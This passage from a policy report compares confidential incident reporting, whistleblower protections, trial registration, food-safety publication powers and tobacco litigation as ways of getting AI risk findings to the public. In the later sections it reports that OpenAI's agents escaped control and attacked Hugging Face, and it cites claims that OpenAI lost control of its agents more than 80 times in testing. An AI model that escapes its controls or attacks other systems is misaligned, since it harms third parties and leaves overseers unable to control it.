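Pilots had reason to avoid the FAA's reporting programme, because many would have been reporting their own errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. Their union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself, and the FAA accepted that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the programme, as the *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* explains. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the system instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work on 15 April 1976, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*.

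The system protects pilots by hiding their identities. The FAA may not ask NASA who was involved in an incident, and NASA may not reveal it. The system also limits the punishment if the FAA learns of the incident from another source. Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, strays into restricted airspace and sends NASA a report within ten days. If the FAA then discovers this on radar, it can still record the violation against the pilot but will not impose a penalty.

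Shackelford's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program* explains that a pilot would not qualify for immunity if they entered the airspace deliberately or if their mistake involved a crime or an accident. The FAA must also not have found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years (NASA, 2021). These limits stop people from using a report as permission to break the rules.

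By 1997 the number of reports had risen from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, most of them from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The contrast with the FAA's six-month trial, which received no reports, is good evidence that people care who receives their report. The comparison is imperfect because the trial was short and pilots had more time to learn about NASA's system. The number of reports also doesn't show how many accidents the system prevented.

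### Is there anything similar for AI?

AI has no reporting system that combines a neutral recipient, guaranteed confidentiality and immunity from punishment. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Like the FAA in 1975, the office both receives reports and enforces the rules. But an employee reporting an employer has less to fear from a regulator than a pilot confessing a mistake. The employee's main worry is that the company will find out.

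Some non-profit organisations offer part of what NASA provides. Psst, founded in 2024, lets technology workers store information in an encrypted digital safe and can connect people who have similar concerns. Third Opinion lets AI insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential details. Both could help an employee decide whether a worry is serious, but neither can stop a company from firing or suing that employee.

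Confidentiality is also harder to provide in AI. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a confusing chart, so NASA can protect the author by removing the name. But if only 12 people saw the results of a test on an unreleased model, the company can question all 12.

The aviation model would probably work best for AI staff who make mistakes themselves. An engineer who accidentally gave a model access to the internet, for example, might report it quickly if the company had promised not to punish honest errors. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened an email and reported it. Such a promise might not have protected her, because OpenAI accuses her of more than one breach, but a published policy would have shown staff how the company treats people who report their own mistakes.

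### What happens to whistleblowers

A confidential channel can fail, and some whistleblowers want to be named, so many countries also forbid employers to retaliate. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how often people suffer for reporting wrongdoing. Beri and Baker picked 30 cases at random from two lists of whistleblowers, Wikipedia's and the Government Accountability Project's. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They used interviews and news reports to answer 58 questions about each case.

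Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 (57%) certainly suffered retaliation, and three others may have, which would raise the share to 67%. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half, though a few did better afterwards. Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a Californian utility, received $2.5 million from the settlement.

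At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had moral motives. Whistleblowers have good reason to claim such motives, so Beri and Baker also looked at other people's accounts and at what each person stood to gain. At least a third also held a grudge, which a company will naturally point to, though a grudge doesn't make an employee's claims false.

Only four people (13%) tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later identified. Beri and Baker think the low figure partly reflects their choice of cases, because journalists find it easier to make a named person famous. They also warn that their sample leaves out people whose reports had no effect and people who never reported anything. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous, or too low, because the sample misses anyone whose employer silenced them before the public heard.

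Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. An internal hotline is therefore useful, but a law that protected only internal reports would have left most of these people unprotected once they went outside.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found even more retaliation in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the frauds to light. Of the employees who were named, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly, though their employers might have disputed some of these accounts.

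### Paying people to report

Dyck and his co-authors also found evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. The False Claims Act, an American law, gives people who reveal fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. Healthcare companies are especially exposed to such claims because they bill public insurance programmes so often. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

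The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to Beri and Baker, the programme led to more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips but made awards to only 47 people.

An AI employee could already use the SEC's programme if a developer misled investors about its safety. Such a report is easier to imagine now that Anthropic has filed for a share sale. But a reward that depends on a penalty is worth nothing if the company hasn't broken a law, and even if it has, the penalty may be too small. California can fine a frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of its AI safety law, SB 53. The law offers no reward, but if it gave whistleblowers 30% of the fine, they would get at most $300,000 per violation, and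 many AI researchers have far more than that in company shares. Beri and Baker note Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC does unless the fines are very high.

### Which laws cover AI workers?

In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues advised California to adopt "clear whistleblower protections" for AI. The state did so that September in SB 53. Other places rely on broader employment law or on rules that cover many industries.

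| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | What they may report | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate |
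| New York's labour law | In force | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU whistleblower directive | Has applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, under some conditions, the public |
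| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill from May 2025, not yet law | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | The employer, federal officials and Congress |
| British employment law | In force | Employees, agency staff and some contractors | Lawbreaking, or a danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer, regulators and, under some conditions, the public |

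New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers removed whistleblower protections from an earlier draft, so AI workers there depend on the general labour law.

SB 53 is the only law in the table written specifically for frontier developers and already in force, but it is narrow. It doesn't cover a salesperson or an ordinary programmer who comes across a dangerous test result, though other California law protects any employee who reports a crime. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That definition would exclude a chatbot that worsened the delusions of thousands of users one at a time.

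SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the people it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This would help settle disputes like the one over the October firings at OpenAI. However, telling METR about a danger is not a protected report under SB 53, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

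Nobody outside the state government can tell yet how much AI workers use the law. California's attorney general must publish the first annual summary of their reports by January 2027.

### An engineer who thinks a lawful release is dangerous

Imagine an engineer in San Francisco whose job is to test a developer's new model. She concludes that it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Her managers read her results, disagree with her and release the model. They have followed the company's published safety policy and broken no law. She wants to post online that the release is dangerous.

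SB 53 would protect her if she took her results to the attorney general, because it covers her job and doesn't require the danger to be illegal. It would not protect her for the post. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so the company could fire her for it. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers, so Anthropic could use it against the Pentagon but Anthropic's staff could not use it against the company.

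If she publishes her test results, the company could dismiss her and also sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. If she gives only her opinion, a lawsuit is less likely, but readers have no evidence to check. The people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter had the same difficulty.

Moving to New York would not help her, because the labour law there protects reports to supervisors and public bodies but not to the public. The federal bill has the same gap, so it would not protect her for the post even if Congress passed it.

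In Paris her position would depend on whether the release was lawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so she might reasonably believe that the company had broken it, and the EU directive protects people who are reasonably mistaken about a breach. She could go public if the danger to the public was imminent or obvious, or if she had first reported it to the authorities and they had failed to act in time. If she accepted that the company had met all its obligations, the directive would not apply.

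She would have the best chance of protection in London. British law protects workers who disclose a danger to health, even if nobody has broken a law, and a contract cannot take that protection away. Before going public, she would normally have to raise the matter with her employer, unless she had reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. She must also believe that the information is substantially true and not be acting for personal gain, and an employment tribunal must think it was reasonable to tell the public.

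It is hard to predict whether a post would meet that last condition. If she wrote only "this model is dangerous", her post might fail because it contained an opinion and no information. Describing exactly how the model helped with the virus would provide plenty of information, but a tribunal could easily decide that publishing it was unreasonable. Her best option is probably to describe the test and its result in general terms and leave out the method. Even then, she wouldn't find out whether the law protected her until she had lost her job and brought a claim.

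An AI worker in California is safest reporting her concerns to the attorney general and saying nothing online. John Buse did much the same in 2000, when he warned the drug regulator about Avandia but said nothing publicly.

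## What has brought risk findings out when those who held them wanted them kept quiet?

A whistleblower law helps only if someone is willing to risk speaking. People need less courage under rules that settle who will publish a finding before anyone knows what it is, or that give the decision to someone with less to lose. Medicine, food safety and the courts have used such rules, and lawmakers have begun to write some for AI.

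### Medical journals and the sponsor's veto

Betty Dong's thyroid study went unpublished for years because her contract let the sponsor veto publication. In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tried to make such contracts useless. The editors announced that they would not review or publish a study if its sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication.

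The rule works because a drug company wants its successes to appear in a leading journal, and it signs the contract before it knows the trial's result. If it insists on a veto so that it can suppress a bad result, it can't publish a good one there. The rule also lets a researcher cite the journals' policy when she refuses a veto, which is easier than accusing the sponsor of bad faith.

In 2005 Michelle Mello and colleagues reported a survey of administrators at 107 American medical schools. More than 85% said they would not let a company decide whether to publish results. But half would let the company draft the paper, and 41% would let it stop researchers from sharing the data after the trial. The survey doesn't show what the schools accepted before 2001, so the editors may not be the only reason most schools refused to give companies control over publication.

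AI developers don't need to publish in a journal, because they can announce a model on their own websites. Outside evaluators could refuse as a group to work for any company that keeps a veto over what they publish, but a developer can replace a single evaluator that refuses. Large customers have more power, because a hospital chain or a government could refuse to buy a model unless outsiders had tested it and were free to publish the results.

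### Declaring the test before the result

Researchers who are free to publish can still choose which results to emphasise. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Registration prevents them from presenting that one as the trial's purpose, because they must name the main outcome in a public database beforehand. The US government opened such a database, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and in 2004 the journal editors said they would require registration.

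*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

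The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the declared one. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate.

### Why registration may not explain the whole fall

Every trial in the later group was registered and recent, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed to the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The government institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the fall.

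The choice of outcome explains little of the fall in the share of trials that found a benefit. Many of the early trials judged a treatment by its effect on something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is often easier to improve than survival. But among the trials on their list whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, 7 of 14 early trials found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

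Registered trials elsewhere succeed more often. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* examined 83 registered trials with results and found success in 55% of those with industry funding and 25% of the rest. It counted a treatment as successful if it was better than the alternative or no worse. Even so, registration alone evidently doesn't lower the success rate to 8%.

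These trials are mostly evidence of researchers' hopes colouring their reports. GlaxoSmithKline's drug Avandia is a better example of a company hiding harm. In 2004 New York State sued the company, accusing it of concealing studies of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The company admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to post its trial results online. The cardiologist Steven Nissen later found 42 Avandia trials, of which only 15 had appeared in journals. In 2007 he and a colleague calculated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. Disclosure let outsiders raise an alarm that John Buse had been afraid to repeat in public, although the later re-examination of a large trial did not confirm it.

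A duty to publish also needs someone to enforce it. A 2007 law required many American trials to post results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that 41% had posted results on time and 64% had posted them at all. The regulator sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021. Trials that do report results have become faster. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* gives a median delay of 29 months for 2007 and 10 months for 2020, though the later figure leaves out trials that had yet to report.

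AI has no comparable registry. Before testing a model, a developer could tell a public body which tests it would run, what score would count as dangerous and when it would publish. If the date passed without a result, the public would know the developer was withholding one and would grow suspicious. The developer could file the questions under seal so nobody could train a model on them. Researchers would still need to invent new tests as they discovered what a model could do, and they could label those results as unplanned.

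### An agency that can publish its advice to ministers

During the mad cow episode, ministers repeated the scientists' reassurance and dropped their warning. The Food Standards Agency, which Britain set up in April 2000, can publish a warning that ministers leave out. It is a government department run by a board instead of a minister. Section 19 of the Food Standards Act 1999 lets it publish the advice it gives ministers, unless another law forbids it. The agency must first consider any reasons for confidentiality. Ministers can still reject the advice, but they can't count on keeping it from the public.

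In its first years the agency told the public that mad cow disease might have spread to sheep, although nobody had found a case in a British flock. It did not advise people to stop eating lamb. This was more candid than the reassurances of 1990 because it told people about the uncertainty as well as giving them advice.

The evidence on trust is favourable but weak. A government-commissioned review by Baroness Dean in 2005 found that most of the people and organisations it consulted thought the agency acted independently, although many thought it was biased in favour of genetically modified food and against organic food. In the agency's own recent surveys, roughly seven in ten people who know about it say they trust it. There is no baseline from before the agency existed, and trust may have risen anyway as memories of mad cow disease faded.

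The agency has hesitated at least once when publication would hurt someone. In 2014 it tested supermarket chickens for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. It had planned to name the shops, but left the names out of the first results in August. It published the names in November, along with the finding that 70% of the chickens carried the bacteria. The agency was free to wait because section 19 allows it to publish but doesn't require it to.

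A government can also take a subject away from an independent agency. In 2010 ministers moved nutrition policy in England to the health department, saying they wanted to bring public health work together. The agency had been promoting "traffic light" food labels that large manufacturers disliked. It lost influence over the subject without anyone censoring it, though this doesn't show that the move was a reprisal.

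Neither of the main government bodies that test AI models has a power like the one in section 19. The American centre stopped publishing evaluations when officials told it to, and Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a ministry. A similar law would let their staff weigh the security risk of publishing each evaluation and release the harmless ones. They would still depend on developers for access unless the law also required companies to hand over their models.

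### Four decades to open the tobacco files

Courts can force a company to disclose what it would never publish voluntarily. American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, but for about four decades the companies paid them no damages. They outspent the smokers and told juries that smoking was a personal choice.

In 1994 an anonymous source sent about 4,000 pages of one tobacco company's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. That year Minnesota and a large health insurer sued the tobacco industry to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies could not blame the state for choosing to smoke, and the state could afford a long lawsuit. It obtained about 35 million pages of the companies' documents. The companies claimed that many were confidential legal advice, but the judge found evidence that they had used their lawyers to conceal fraud, and ordered them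 to release about 39,000 of these documents.

The case settled in May 1998, more than 44 years after the executives met at the Plaza Hotel. That November, the four largest companies reached a wider settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over its first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion. The companies also had to put their documents online.

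Litigation over AI has moved much faster. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by 2 October, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued in mid-November.

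The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. It also says that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number comes from OpenAI's opponent in court, and a loss of control could mean anything from a brief slip past a filter to another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Still, the public learned of the number about four months after that attack.

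The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the most useful documents will stay private unless a judge orders their release. Companies can also respond to such cases by making evidence harder to obtain. Tobacco lawyers tried to route sensitive research through legal departments to keep it out of court, and an AI company could tell its staff to discuss dangers only by telephone.

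### What AI developers must now disclose

California's SB 53 requires some disclosure before anyone sues. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

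The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and it also requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, New York's RAISE Act originally differed a good deal from California's SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two close together.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
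|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine a year later | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| What the public must receive | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | A summary of the training data | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours |
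| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But most of the risk information that the European law requires goes to regulators rather than the public. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also agreed to publish summaries of their safety frameworks where that is needed to reduce serious risks.

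California also keeps much of this information from the public. Its public records law does not cover incident reports or companies' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state will start publishing anonymised annual summaries of incidents by January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but there are so few frontier developers that it may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying them.

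### The attack that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of SB 53's reporting rule, and the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

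Before passing the bill, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of incident it covered to those that cause harm and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an official analysis for the California Assembly. The public heard about the July attack anyway because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, no other company would have noticed.

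In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have learned from the hack. It also had little to lose by asking, since the hack was already public and stricter rules would bind its rivals.

SB 53 has no routine check on whether companies do what their frameworks promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois tried to close this gap by requiring independent audits in its own law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

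No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which cover misleading claims about any kind of product.

### Attempts to override the states

When Congress required a one-line warning on cigarette packets, it also barred states from requiring a stronger one. People who oppose federal override of state AI laws fear the same outcome for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed an attempt to put a similar measure into the defence bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In August 2026 the consultancy KPMG said it was still unclear whether the California, New York or Illinois laws would be targets.

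Congress has since considered new versions. A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A strong federal law could make AI safer but leave the public less informed if officials tested models in secret and companies no longer had to publish anything.

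### Does a ban on misleading statements make companies more candid?

Suppose a developer's safety team thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The company could say that the model is safe, that it takes safety very seriously, or that its staff put the risk at 10%. SB 53 makes it legally risky to say the model is safe, but it doesn't discourage the company from saying it takes safety very seriously, which commits it to almost nothing. Disclosing the 10% estimate would be the most informative, but a plaintiff could quote it later.

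SB 53's ban on false statements gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer vague ones. The duty to publish frameworks and model reports limits this, because the company must say something about its tests. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. An honest estimate of a 10% risk that turns out to be wrong should therefore be safe under SB 53, though it could still hurt the company in a different lawsuit.

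Some evidence comes from American companies, which have long faced lawsuits for misleading investors. Douglas Skinner found in 1994 that companies gave early warning of about 25% of very bad quarterly results, compared with less than 10% of other results, and argued that they did so partly to avoid being sued. But in 2009 Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders had sued them over their disclosures. The threat of a lawsuit seems to encourage companies to release bad news that will soon come out anyway. A forecast about AI may have no date by which it must come out, so Skinner's result gives less reason to expect companies to be candid about it.

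The ban also applies to exaggeration. A chief executive who said that a model could design a plague, when the company's tests had shown that it couldn't, would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. Prosecutors are unlikely to prioritize such a case, but the ban gives companies a reason to check alarming claims as well as reassuring ones.

The ban may influence developers more through investigations than through fines. A million-dollar fine is trivial to a large developer, but to prove that a statement was misleading, the state has to find out what the company knew, which gives it grounds to demand internal test results and messages. A company that expects this has a reason to keep its public statements consistent with its private ones, or to write less down. Researchers could look for the first effect by counting the specific, checkable claims developers made about catastrophic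 risk before and after January 2026, and comparing them with claims about job losses, which the ban doesn't cover.
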